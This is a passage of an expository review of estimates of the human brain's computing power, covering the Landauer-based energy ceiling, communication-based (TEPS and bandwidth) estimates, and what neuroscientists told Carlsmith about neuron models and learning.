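Poor matches between these networks and the brain don't show that the brain needs more than 10^15 FLOP/s. If a network does the same task in an unfamiliar way, its computing power is still enough for that task. The poor match may also have little to do with computing power. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to classify images using the same parts of each picture that people found important, the networks became better at predicting the responses of IT neurons.

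## What energy and physics rule out: the limit method

The brain must obey the laws of thermodynamics, so physics can set an upper limit on its computation without any theory of what neurons or brain regions do. Some physical limits are too high to be useful. Carlsmith mentions Seth Lloyd's 2000 calculation that a one-kilogram laptop could perform up to 5 × 10^50 operations per second, though its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. The limit method uses a much lower limit, based on the minimum energy needed to erase information.

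### The energy needed to erase a bit

A bit is a physical system with two possible states, such as a capacitor that is either charged or uncharged. To erase the bit, a machine puts it into the same state whichever of the two it was in before, so the bit keeps no trace of its old value.

Entropy measures how many states a system could be in. If all the states are equally likely, it equals k times the natural logarithm of their number, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Going from two possible states to one lowers a bit's entropy by k ln 2, and ln 2 is about 0.69. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the bit loses. They gain it as heat, and the amount of heat depends on their absolute temperature T, in kelvins. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer arrived at the result now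 known as Landauer's principle:

minimum energy to erase one bit = k × T × ln 2

In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, calls this almost a restatement of the definition of temperature, the exchange rate between energy and entropy. A brain or computer can absorb some entropy in its own parts for a while, but eventually it has to release heat. For the brain, T is about 310 kelvins, the temperature of the blood and skull that carry its heat away, so cold air outside the head doesn't reduce the energy required.

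The calculation for a brain that uses 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, is:

- energy per bit: 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.69 = about 3 × 10^-21 joules;
- erasures: 20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) = about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

Twenty watts is at the high end of the estimates, which mostly run from 10 to 20. By one loose estimate, about 40% of the brain's energy goes to tasks other than signalling, such as making proteins, and leaving that out lowers the limit to 4 × 10^21. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) describes how Jamadar's laboratory reviewed brain-imaging studies and found that a brain working on a task uses only 5% more energy than a brain at rest. That extra watt doesn't measure the computation the task needs, because neurons also signal at rest.

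Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, gives a higher limit of 1.6 × 10^22 erasures per second. He also assumes 20 watts and body temperature, but he uses 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. This is probably a slip, because the formula gives that value if the natural logarithm of 2 is replaced with the base-10 logarithm, 0.30. Correcting it lowers his limit to about 7 × 10^21.

### How secure the erasure limit is

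Landauer's formula applies to the special case in which both values of the bit are equally likely and a single reservoir absorbs the heat. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute explains in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020) that physicists now have a more general version, in which the minimum energy is proportional to the drop in entropy. For example, a bit that is 0 nine times out of ten has only 0.47 bits of entropy, so erasing it can take less than half the energy given by Landauer's formula.

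Even this version is hard to apply to a brain, because the brain constantly takes in new information, performs many computations at once, and has correlations between distant parts. Wolpert thought a rigorous calculation would be a large research project, but he accepted the simple one as a first-pass upper limit on erasures.

Not everyone accepts Landauer's principle. According to a critical essay in Inference (2019), its central claim is that the logic of a computation fixes the minimum heat, whatever the hardware. This makes the principle attractive for the brain, whose hardware nobody fully understands. Norton argues that the theory rests on "inconsistently implemented idealizations", or simplifying assumptions that it applies in some places and drops in others. Carlsmith's understanding is that most experts accept the principle, and some experiments appear to confirm it. If Norton is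 right, the limit of 7 × 10^21 erasures loses its basis, but some of the arguments below about neurons' energy use would still hold.

### From erased bits to FLOP/s

If the brain performed standard FLOPs, a limit on bit erasures would easily convert into a limit on FLOP/s. A FLOP takes two n-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases at least n bits unless the machine keeps one of the inputs. A 20-watt computer at body temperature could therefore perform at most about 9 × 10^20 8-bit FLOP/s, which rounds to the 10^21 in Carlsmith's second headline probability. Actual circuits also erase bits in the intermediate steps. Hänninen and colleagues estimated in 2011 that the most efficient digital multiplier design at the time erased 8n^2 bits, or 512 when multiplying two 8-bit numbers.

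The brain's operations may be nothing like FLOPs, however. Carlsmith illustrates this by extending his comparison of brick and steel bridges. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the builder learns that the old bridge contains no more than 100,000 pounds of it. If the old bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks are enough for a new one, but if it is steel, the builder learns little from the mortar limit about how many bricks the new bridge will need.

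Factoring a large product of two primes takes many FLOPs but in principle erases no bits. The product has only one pair of prime factors, so replacing it with those factors loses no information.

Converting 7 × 10^21 erasures into a limit of 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s assumes that, on average, each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit and one FLOP is enough to reproduce what matters about that operation.

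Several arguments for this concern the kind of computing brains do. Riedel points out that human-written software constantly erases bits. Brains also have to reduce a lot of information to a few decisions. When trillions of photons bounce off a rock flying towards your head, your brain has to turn the ones that reach your eyes into a choice between dodging left and dodging right. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, expects roughly one erasure per operation in computing systems generally. He thinks it's unusual to do many complicated things with a bit before erasing it.

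One FLOP per erasure is also more than enough if the brain's basic operations are as simple as those of a logic gate, because each FLOP consists of many logic operations. Riedel considers a simple logic operation a more natural unit than a FLOP.

The ceiling depends a lot on the conversion. ATP, which appears in the last two rows, is the molecule that supplies most of the energy cells use. Carlsmith estimates that the brain can use at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second.

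| Assumption | Highest FLOP/s on 20 watts |
|---|---|
| One bit erased per FLOP | 7 × 10^21 |
| 4-bit FLOPs, 4 bits erased by each | 2 × 10^21 |
| 8-bit FLOPs, 8 bits erased by each | 9 × 10^20 |
| 4-bit digital multiplications, 128 bits erased by each | 5 × 10^19 |
| 8-bit digital multiplications, 512 bits erased by each | 1 × 10^19 |
| One ATP molecule per FLOP | 2 × 10^20 |
| Ten ATP molecules per FLOP | 2 × 10^19 |

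### Computing without erasing

The main objection to the limit method is that a computer doesn't have to erase bits. Suppose it adds 58 and 23 to get 81. Keeping only the 81 loses information, but if the computer also keeps the 58, it can subtract to recover the 23. The step is then logically reversible, and Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for it.

A computer can carry out any computation with steps like these. It has to save its intermediate results as it goes. Once it has copied out the answer, it can run the computation backwards, which returns its memory to its original state without erasing anything. Riedel estimates that a method Charles Bennett published in 1989 makes a large computation at most two or three times slower. In principle, then, a 20-watt machine could perform far more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

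For this reason, Christiano told Open Philanthropy that the energy needed to erase bits can't by itself limit the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. He imagined proteins that multiply a list of numbers by a large matrix. Under Landauer's principle, they could do this with almost no energy as long as the multiplication lost no information, and such multiplications are just as useful for deep learning as ordinary ones. Kaplan didn't think this was a helpful example of what the brain could be doing. But Christiano argued that if evolution had produced components like these, brains might have relied on them from the start.

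Wolpert doesn't think reversible logic avoids the limit. He argues that before the computer can start a new problem, it has to erase the old input and everything it stored along the way, which cancels the energy savings. If he is right, the limit on erasures is much closer to a limit on computation. Riedel answers that for most interesting computations, the inputs and outputs are much smaller than the intermediate results, often exponentially smaller, so erasing only the inputs and outputs would take little energy. Carlsmith sides with Riedel on the theory but notes that the controversy continues.

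A machine can carry out a logically reversible step and still waste a lot of heat. To dissipate less energy than Landauer's limit, it needs both reversible logic and hardware that is almost free of friction, electrical resistance and other losses.

### Whether neurons could avoid the limit

Human engineers are far from building such hardware. A V100 chip uses 300 watts to perform 10^14 FLOP/s, so each FLOP takes about a billion times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratory, says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020) that the closest examples are still simple devices such as oscillators. The biggest challenge is making them fast without losing more energy.

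Neurons look poorly suited to this kind of computing. They are large and warm, and making their signals strong enough to stand out from noise produces heat. Neurotransmitters cross synapses by diffusion, which always increases entropy. Frank contrasts this with superconducting circuits, which can send pulses at high speed with very little loss. A typical spike in the cortex uses 10^10 to 10^11 kT of energy, and Wolpert describes it as a lot of complicated machinery for sending a single bit along an axon.

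Christiano bases his own argument for a limit on ATP. One molecule releases about 25 kT, enough to erase 36 bits at the Landauer limit. He would be extremely surprised if the brain got more useful computation from one ATP molecule than engineers get from one FLOP, and he was willing to bet that the brain needs at least ten molecules to match one FLOP. He was therefore very confident that 10^20 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, even though he rejects the argument from erasure alone.

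Neurons could still hide large amounts of efficient computation. Kaplan doubts this because neurons don't differ much between species. If each of our neurons did a great deal of computing internally, so presumably would the neurons of simple animals that have very few, and we would have to explain how and when this ability evolved.

Some biological machinery is very efficient, though. Wolpert helped show that ribosomes, which assemble proteins, come within about a factor of 100 of Landauer's limit. Frank suggests that chemical reactions near equilibrium, or slow changes involved in plasticity, might do something useful using less than kT per operation, but he has no evidence that they do. As a first approximation, he would assume that they add little to the computation needed to simulate a brain, though he isn't confident of this.

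Carlsmith finds these arguments about hardware more persuasive than the ones about software. The hardware arguments compare the energy neurons use with the computation they seem to perform with it, and hardly use Landauer's principle. The ceiling of 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is therefore a well-supported judgement about biology, but much less certain than a law of physics.

### What the ceiling rules out

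The ceiling is seven million times 10^15 FLOP/s, so it doesn't show whether 10^15 is enough. Kaplan compares it to using the world's population as an upper limit on fraudulent votes in an American presidential election. Riedel also expects the true figure to be far lower, because most of the brain's entropy-generating processes, such as maintaining cells, have nothing to do with computing.

The ceiling does conflict with the idea that matching the brain's task performance requires simulating its chemistry, because estimates for such simulations start at 10^25 FLOP/s, far above the ceiling. Those estimates could still be correct, since simulating a process can take far more computation than the process itself performs. For example, a transistor-by-transistor simulation of a 6502 microprocessor ran at about one kilohertz on a computer with a clock speed of about one gigahertz, so the computer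 went through about a million clock cycles for each cycle of the simulated chip.

Part of the gap arises because physical processes can perform some operations directly. An analogue circuit can add two numbers by joining two wires, since the currents combine. Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated in 1998 that multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 4 to 8 transistors in an analogue circuit and about 3,000 in a digital one. Wolpert expects that the brain's biochemistry also directly performs some operations that are difficult to simulate in silicon. Riedel accepts the step from erasures to FLOP/s only if a digital computer can simulate the brain's computation with modest overhead, though he would be shocked if it couldn't.

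Scaled to the whole brain, the seven-layer network that imitates a cortical neuron needs about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is under the ceiling. But if each FLOP is an 8-bit operation that erases at least eight bits, the total is at least 1.5 × 10^22 bit erasures per second, about twice what the brain's energy allows. So the brain can't do the network's arithmetic the way a standard computer would. It might get the same results by other physical means that take this much arithmetic to reproduce, but this is less likely because much smaller models also imitate the same cell.

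Sandberg does a similar calculation with the Hodgkin-Huxley model. Giving every synapse its own copy of the model, with 8,000 synapses per neuron, takes about 10^21 FLOP/s. At that rate, a 20-watt computer at body temperature would reach Landauer's limit if each operation erased about seven bits.

### How far the brain is above the minimum

Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy of kT for each bit of information they observe. If the brain spent all its 20 watts at that efficiency, it would handle 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^16 bits per second. That range includes 10^15, but it is in bits rather than FLOPs, and no one has established how many FLOPs correspond to each bit. Carlsmith was also unsure what "observing" a bit means here.

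Sandberg gets a much larger gap from a 2010 study by Monteforte and Wolf, who found that a network of simple model neurons loses roughly one bit of information per spike. With 10^11 neurons each firing once a second, the brain would lose 10^11 bits per second. Erasing bits at that rate takes about 3 × 10^-10 watts at Landauer's limit, so the brain would be using almost 10^11 times the minimum power.

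This example also casts doubt on the assumption of one FLOP per erased bit. Even the simplest model on Carlsmith's list needs 10^13 FLOP/s to compute the firing decisions of 10^11 neurons, which is 100 FLOPs for every bit lost. The ceiling of 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s still holds because it counts all the bits that 20 watts could erase, and a real brain probably erases far fewer. A tighter limit based on the number of bits the brain actually erases would also need a new estimate of the FLOPs per bit.

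Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, separate the energy neurons use to compute from the energy they use to send signals. If all 20 watts were split between communication and computation at 35 to 1, computation would get about 0.56 watts, enough to erase at most 1.9 × 10^20 bits per second. This would lower the ceiling by a factor of 36, but only if their definition of computation includes everything a computer would have to reproduce.

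They also calculate that a neuron's computation takes 10^8 times as much energy per bit as the physical minimum. At 0.56 watts, the whole brain would therefore compute only about 2 × 10^12 bits per second. Matching it could take more than 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, because a neuron may combine signals from thousands of synapses to produce each bit of output, and a computer might need at least one FLOP for each signal.

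People also disagree about which minimum energy per operation to compare the brain with. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. The writer jacob_cannel objected that a synapse does an analogue multiplication and addition, which needs far more energy than flipping a binary switch, and that most of the energy goes to the connections. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* is a reply to him. Either view implies a ceiling well below 7 × 10^21, because an inefficient brain performs fewer operations than its energy would allow, and if each operation has a higher minimum energy, 20 watts can power fewer of them.

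Computers also use much more energy to move numbers than to add them. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites estimates that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (2 × 10^-14 joules), while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, about 64,000 times as much. At those rates, 10^15 additions per second would use 20 watts, the same as a brain uses. Fetching the numbers from memory for every addition would use another 1.3 million watts.

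## Inferring computation from communication in the brain

Moving numbers takes time as well as energy, and computers often have to wait for data before they can do arithmetic. TOP500, which ranks supercomputers, publishes results for two tests, Linpack and HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradient). A processor can use each number it fetches many times in Linpack but only a few times in HPCG. TOP500's *HPCG* (2025) lists the top-ranked machine, El Capitan, at 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s on Linpack and 1.7 × 10^16 on HPCG, which is less than 1% of its Linpack result. Another supercomputer, Fugaku, performs 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s on HPCG, under 4% of the 4.4 × 10^17 listed for it on Linpack in TOP500's *Highlights* (2025).

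The communication method relies on the idea that a well-designed system shouldn't have far more arithmetic units than its connections can supply with data. If evolution produced a well-designed brain, the amount of information the brain moves around should be some guide to how much it computes.

The brain seems to use a lot of energy on communication. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) estimates that at least 10% of the brain's energy goes to sending signals along axons, and Levy and Calvert put the share much higher in the cortex. Communication is also easier to measure than computation, because researchers can count the spikes that carry most of the brain's long-distance messages, but nobody knows what to count as one operation.

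### The brain's traversed edges per second

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). The Graph 500 benchmark gives a computer a very large random graph and a starting point. The computer finds all the vertices joined to that point, then all the vertices joined to those, and so on. Its score is the number of traversed edges per second (TEPS). The task involves very little arithmetic, and most of the work is fetching data from unpredictable places in memory or from other processors.

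A brain can't run this benchmark, but AI Impacts treats neurons as vertices and synapses as edges, so that a spike arriving at a synapse traverses one edge. With its estimates of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the calculation is:

- low: 1.8 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second = 1.8 × 10^13 TEPS;
- high: 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 2 spikes per second = 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

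To convert the brain's TEPS to FLOP/s, AI Impacts compared the TEPS and FLOP/s of the eight best computers on the Graph 500 list. These computers averaged 1.7 billion TEPS per 10^12 FLOP/s, with a median of 1.9 billion. Using the average, the brain's TEPS convert to about 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts used the median, which gives a slightly lower range of 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17.

Even the low end of this estimate is about ten times 10^15 FLOP/s. But the estimate isn't fully independent of the mechanistic method, because the brain's TEPS are the spikes passing through its synapses each second. The calculation uses a ratio of 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS, so it assigns 500 to 600 FLOPs to each spike through a synapse. Carlsmith's high estimate for synaptic transmission is 100. The larger figure reflects how much arithmetic capacity engineers put into supercomputers about a decade ago,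 not evidence about synapses.

The comparison also assumes that following an edge takes about as much communication as delivering a spike. A researcher at AI Impacts expected this to change the estimate by less than a factor of two. The benchmark's graphs average 32 edges per vertex, compared with 3,600 to 6,400 connections per neuron, but search time depends mainly on the total number of edges. If the brain's connections are more local than those of a random graph, they should be easier to follow.

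### Whether the ratio holds for AI chips

Eight computers is a small sample, and several were the same model, IBM's Blue Gene/Q. Some machines used only part of their hardware for the benchmark. Tianhe-2 used 6% of its processor cores, so AI Impacts scaled its FLOP/s down to match. The only check outside the sample was a Kepler graphics processor, which had about 10^9 TEPS and 10^12 FLOP/s.

A more recent record allows a better test of the old ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS. Nvidia reports that 8,192 H100 chips together reached 4.1 × 10^14 TEPS, or 5 × 10^10 per chip. At the old ratio, each chip should perform about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Even the older V100 performs up to 10^14 FLOP/s, about three times that estimate.

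Part of this difference comes from precision. TOP500 ranks machines by their 64-bit arithmetic, as R&D World explains, while the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s is for 16-bit arithmetic, which is much faster. A 64-bit comparison is possible using a machine on the TOP500 list built from Nvidia's GH200, which combines an H100-generation graphics chip with an ordinary processor. If the machine contains 64 GH200s, as its core count suggests, each performs about 4.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Dividing this by the H100's TEPS gives about 900 FLOP/s per TEPS, less than twice the old ratio.

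| Source of the ratio | FLOP/s per TEPS | Implied FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Eight supercomputers, median | 530 | 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 |
| Eight supercomputers, mean | 590 | 1.1 × 10^16 to 3.8 × 10^17 |
| Kepler graphics processor | 1,000 | 1.8 × 10^16 to 6.4 × 10^17 |
| H100's TEPS, GH200's 64-bit FLOP/s | 900 | 1.6 × 10^16 to 5.8 × 10^17 |
| H100's TEPS, V100's 16-bit FLOP/s | 2,000 | 3.6 × 10^16 to 1.3 × 10^18 |

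The last row is an underestimate, because an H100 is faster than a V100. So the ratio roughly holds for 64-bit arithmetic but not for the lower-precision arithmetic that AI systems mostly use. This is a serious problem for the method, because adding low-precision arithmetic units to a chip without improving its connections raises the estimate for the brain, although nothing about the brain has changed.

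TEPS are more useful for checking whether a machine could handle the brain's communication. Carlsmith assumes that it could when he estimates the FLOP/s needed. The best machine in 2014 reached 2.4 × 10^13 TEPS, near the bottom of the estimated range for the brain, and the H100 cluster is near the top. However, the cluster's graph had 35 trillion edges, between a ninth and a fifth of the number of synapses that AI Impacts assumes.

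### Christiano's comparison with a V100

Paul Christiano measured communication in bytes. In Open Philanthropy's notes of his discussions with Carlsmith, he starts by estimating the information in one spike. If a neuron fires about once a second, and the timing of the spike matters to the nearest millisecond, the spike can come at any of 1,000 moments, so its timing carries log2(1000), or about 10 bits. Timing to the nearest microsecond would only double this.

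A spike could carry ten bits if its timing were free of noise. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, give a measured value of about 2 bits per spike across many species and firing rates. Using this value would reduce Christiano's figures by a factor of five.

How much the brain can communicate also depends on distance, because longer connections take up more space and energy. About 10^8 axons cross the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres, and they make up a significant fraction of the total length of all axons. If each carries 10 bits per second, together they carry about 10^8 bytes per second. Christiano thinks the brain probably moves at most 10^9 bytes per second over long distances and at most 10^11 over short distances, within which each neuron can reach about 10 million neighbours. The short-distance figure is about what 10^11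 neurons would send at 10 bits per second each.

A V100 moves 10^12 bytes per second to and from its memory, ten times the brain's short-distance figure. It can exchange 3 × 10^11 bytes per second with other chips, 300 times the long-distance figure. Christiano gives some weight to the argument that if two computers are comparable in one respect and we know nothing about the others, we should guess that they are comparable in those too. Carlsmith's analogy is that if Bob's cheesecake crusts are about as good as Maria's, his fillings probably are too. By this argument, the brain's computing capacity is probably no more than about that of a V100, 10^14 FLOP/s.

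But we do know other things about brains, and Carlsmith adds memory and power to the comparison. The last column below scales the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s in proportion to each resource:

| Resource | V100 | Brain | Brain's FLOP/s if proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance communication | 3 × 10^11 bytes/s | 10^9 bytes/s | 3 × 10^11 |
| Power | 300 watts | 20 watts | 7 × 10^12 |
| Short-distance communication | 10^12 bytes/s | 10^11 bytes/s | 10^13 |
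| Memory, at one byte per synapse | 3 × 10^10 bytes | 10^14 to 10^15 bytes | 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 |

The results differ by a factor of up to ten million, so the answer depends almost entirely on which resource we compare.

Christiano's estimate is also much lower than the one from TEPS, mainly because he counts a spike once as it travels along an axon, while AI Impacts counts it again at each of the thousands of synapses it reaches. AI Impacts' count may be more relevant to a conventional computer, which has to fetch the strength of every synapse a spike reaches from memory, whereas the brain stores each strength at the synapse. At one byte per synapse, 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second would require as many bytes per second, or 10 to 1,000 times a V100's memory bandwidth. Ten V100s can in theory perform 10^15 FLOP/s, but they have only enough bandwidth for the low end of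 this range, and their memory is 300 to 3,000 times too small to hold the strengths of all the synapses.

Christiano's fuller version of the argument would use a production function, a formula for how much a system's performance improves with more computation or more communication. He expects diminishing returns to each, so he thinks a roughly equal split of resources is reasonable in a wide range of cases. If the brain performed the equivalent of 10^20 FLOP/s with the communication he estimates, it would be unclear why evolution hadn't moved some resources from computation to communication. A computer with better communication might also match such a brain with fewer FLOP/s.

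Levy and Calvert's estimate that communication uses 35 times as much energy as computation suggests that the brain divides its resources very unequally between the two. Computation in neurons may use very little energy, or Levy and Calvert may have distinguished computation from communication differently from Christiano, who says the distinction becomes blurry over very short distances, such as within a neuron.

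### Small inputs and outputs

A single neuron also handles little information, which suggests a limit on how much computation it can do. At 10 bits per spike and one spike per second at each of its 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, a neuron receives 10^4 to 10^5 bits per second and sends out about 10. If 10^15 FLOP/s were divided equally among the brain's neurons, each would do 0.1 to 1 FLOP for every bit it receives, which seems about right.

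However, a short question can take an enormous amount of work to answer. Factoring, which Carlsmith uses to separate computation from bit erasure, is also a counterexample to inferring computation from communication. The product of two large primes can fit into 2,048 bits, and so can the two primes, but factoring such a number is so hard that people rely on the difficulty to keep messages secret.

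Christiano gives a similar example. A neuron could in principle receive a logical formula through its synapses and output a single bit indicating whether any combination of true and false values satisfies it. With 100 variables, trying every combination takes about 10^30 attempts, and computer scientists broadly agree that no method does much better on the hardest formulas.

Real neurons are very unlikely to do anything like this. A brain running at the energy-based ceiling of 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s would need more than five years to try all the combinations, even at one FLOP each. The small inputs and outputs are therefore a fair reason to expect modest computation, but they don't limit it. They also can't be used to tell which neuron model is right. The simple threshold neuron and the seven-layer network have the same 1,278 inputs and predict the same spikes, but the network takes about 7,000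 times as much computation.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister measure the information in a whole person's behaviour. An advanced typist produces two words a second, or ten characters. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, and the typist's output is about 10 bits per second. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One record holder spent about 5.5 seconds taking in an arrangement that requires 65 bits to specify, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. The other tasks they list range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects.

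These rates include only differences that matter to the task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, pressing a different key counts as information, but pressing the same key slightly harder doesn't.

Each of the 6 million colour-detecting cone cells in an eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of 1.6 × 10^9 bits per second, roughly 10^8 times the rate of behaviour. Zheng and Meister estimate that one cortical neuron firing a few times a second transmits about 10 bits per second, the same rate as a whole person's behaviour. They consider it unexplained why the brain needs billions of neurons to produce behaviour at that rate.

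A system can do a lot of computation for each bit it outputs, so an output of 10 bits per second doesn't show that a small computer could match a person. The image classifier ResNet-152 uses 10^10 FLOPs to pick one of 1,000 labels for a picture, which is at most 10 bits of output. A mathematician may work for an hour and then write down a single number. If the brain's work takes 10^15 FLOP/s, each bit of behaviour takes 10^14 FLOPs, but the same output rate is equally compatible with a figure a thousand times higher or lower.

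### Why Carlsmith left the method unvetted

Carlsmith gives the communication estimates little weight because he hadn't investigated them much. He included the method mainly to encourage others to work on it. One problem he lists is that the best balance between communication and computation varies from task to task. The balance in computers has also changed over time. Christiano notes that traditional processors do less computation per unit of communication than graphics chips, so an estimate for the brain based on the ratio in traditional processors would be very low.

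Evolution also worked under different constraints from engineers. The most efficient machine in Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025) achieves 6.3 × 10^9 TEPS per watt. AI Impacts' estimate puts the brain at 9 × 10^11 to 3 × 10^13, or 140 to 5,000 times as many. If signalling takes that much less energy in a brain, the best ratio of computation to signalling could be very different too.

Better data could make the method more useful. Neuroscientists would need to measure how much information axons of different lengths carry in a working brain, since the current estimates multiply an average firing rate by an assumed number of bits. Computer engineers could run the TEPS benchmark on AI chips, using graphs with as many links per vertex as the brain has, and compare the results with the chips' low-precision FLOP/s. Christiano's version also needs a realistic production function, which researchers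 could start to estimate by running AI systems on hardware with the same arithmetic speed but different bandwidth and measuring how much their performance changes.

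## What more than thirty specialists said, and how it became a probability

Carlsmith's probabilities depend partly on what specialists told him, because calculation alone doesn't settle how simple a model of a neuron can be or how much computation learning takes. In his acknowledgements, he names 25 people in neuroscience and eight in other fields who talked to him, along with three technical advisers (Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Adam Marblestone). Six more neuroscientists, whom he doesn't name, read or commented on a later draft.

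### How the interviews worked

Open Philanthropy published summaries, rather than transcripts, of many of these conversations after the interviewees had approved them. The conversations covered different topics. *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019* is about different ways of estimating computing power from the brain, while *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter, September 23, 2019* is about the computing power needed to model particular processes in it. *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020* combines points that Marblestone, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, made in conversation and in writing. The notes on the physicist Jess Riedel's views also draw on Riedel's 2018 conversation with another Open Philanthropy analyst.

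Carlsmith did not ask all 33 interviewees the same questions or combine their answers into a single probability, so we can't say how many of them think 10^15 FLOP/s is enough. Several people told him that many in the field would accept neuron models that need less computation than Hodgkin-Huxley, but very few of these comments are on the public record.

Carlsmith interviewed people who had relevant expertise and were willing to discuss the subject, without trying to find a representative sample. Other interviewees had recommended some of them, and some had connections, occasionally distant, to his professional circles. He thinks these selection effects may favour people sympathetic to lower FLOP/s figures. One possible explanation is that someone who considers the question hopeless has little reason to spend an hour on it. Some interviewees had already published their own estimates. Eric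 Drexler, for example, argued in 2019 that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough.

### How simple a neuron model can be

Anthony Zador told Carlsmith that something like an integrate-and-fire model, the simplest kind of spiking model, captures what a neuron contributes to the brain's information processing. He doesn't think a model has to include the gradual opening and closing of channels at each synapse. He believes that glia matter for disease but not for computing, and that neuromodulators add little computation because they act on many cells at once. He also doubts that the brain has major kinds of parts that nobody has found, given how hard people have looked.

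Stephen Larson works on OpenWorm, a project to simulate the worm *C. elegans*. Based on that work, he thinks models as simple as Zador's are unlikely to be enough. He told Carlsmith that no model had yet captured even half of the worm's behaviour.

But the worm is weak evidence for a high FLOP/s figure, because computing power doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Even if each of its 302 neurons needed its own copy of the seven-layer network that imitates a rat cortical cell, the total would be about 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than a tenth of what one V100 chip can perform. Researchers instead lack knowledge of how the worm's neurons behave. Larson's experience still shows that a complete wiring diagram and plenty of computing power aren't enough to find the right model.

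Larson also warned against generalising from the cases where simple models work, because neuroscientists may have succeeded only with the simplest circuits. Marblestone accepted that there is a selection effect but still counted the successes as evidence. Many of them involve the senses and the control of movement, where researchers can identify and measure a circuit's inputs and outputs. Deep in the cortex they usually can't, which could explain the lack of success there even if the neurons are no more complicated.

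Erik De Schutter thought that many common simplifications have no solid scientific foundation and are closer to custom. Shaul Druckmann wasn't convinced that even the detailed models neuroscientists use, which divide a cell into many compartments, capture everything a neuron does, because they are simplifications too. Carlsmith very loosely estimates that running one such model for every neuron would take 10^24 FLOP/s. Druckmann's doubts don't imply that matching the brain would take even more, because a model can have the wrong equations or parameters, and correcting these may take no extra computation.

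Eve Marder studies a circuit that shows why this disagreement is hard to resolve. About 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and related animals produce the rhythms that control its muscles. She and her collaborators have reproduced these rhythms with models that treat each cell as a single compartment. In 2004, Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of the circuit and found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties could produce similar rhythms. A replacement for the circuit therefore doesn't need to copy one exact set of values, and Carlsmith suspects that a computer could generate the rhythms without modelling neurons at all.

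But Marder pointed out that the circuit also has to change smoothly from one mode of operation to another, much as a person speeds up from a slow walk to a fast one. A simple model is good enough for the rhythm, but most computational models can't reproduce these transitions, which depend on some of the cells' complicated machinery. Researchers know that this circuit does both, but Marder said that for most of the brain they don't know what a circuit is doing, so they can't tell which details matter.

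### How much learning adds

Barak Pearlmutter's best guess was that learning about doubles the computation a brain needs. Blake Richards thought it reasonable to multiply by ten for learning, starting from roughly one FLOP per spike through a synapse. At about ten FLOPs per spike, Carlsmith's count of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second would give 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Richards expects the brain's learning method to need about as much computation as the standard way of training artificial networks, partly because people learn so many tasks.

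Konrad Kording also favoured estimates based on that standard method. He differs from the others mainly over what the extra computation for learning should multiply. Doubling a model that needs 10^14 FLOP/s gives 2 × 10^14, well under 10^15. But Kording suggested that learning may involve ion channels as well as synapses, and he thinks neurons are very non-linear. If the neurons already needed 10^20 FLOP/s before any learning, doubling would give 2 × 10^20. Two people could therefore agree that learning doubles the computation and still differ by a factor of a million on the total.

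Kording doubted precise estimates in general. He said glia would double the required computation, but that the estimates were probably already off by so many orders of magnitude that a factor of two hardly mattered.

Eric Jonas had heard no convincing argument for a limit on how much information a neuron can store internally. He thought active dendrites could conceivably need ten to 100,000 times as much computation as a model that simply adds up a neuron's inputs. If the simple model takes 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain, the range is 10^15 to 10^19 FLOP/s. Discoveries elsewhere in biology, such as the roles of RNA that doesn't code for proteins, had led him to expect more complexity in living systems. He also thought researchers are too quick to believe that the brain does whatever is currently popular in machine learning, which is a reason to be wary of estimates based on how artificial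 networks learn.

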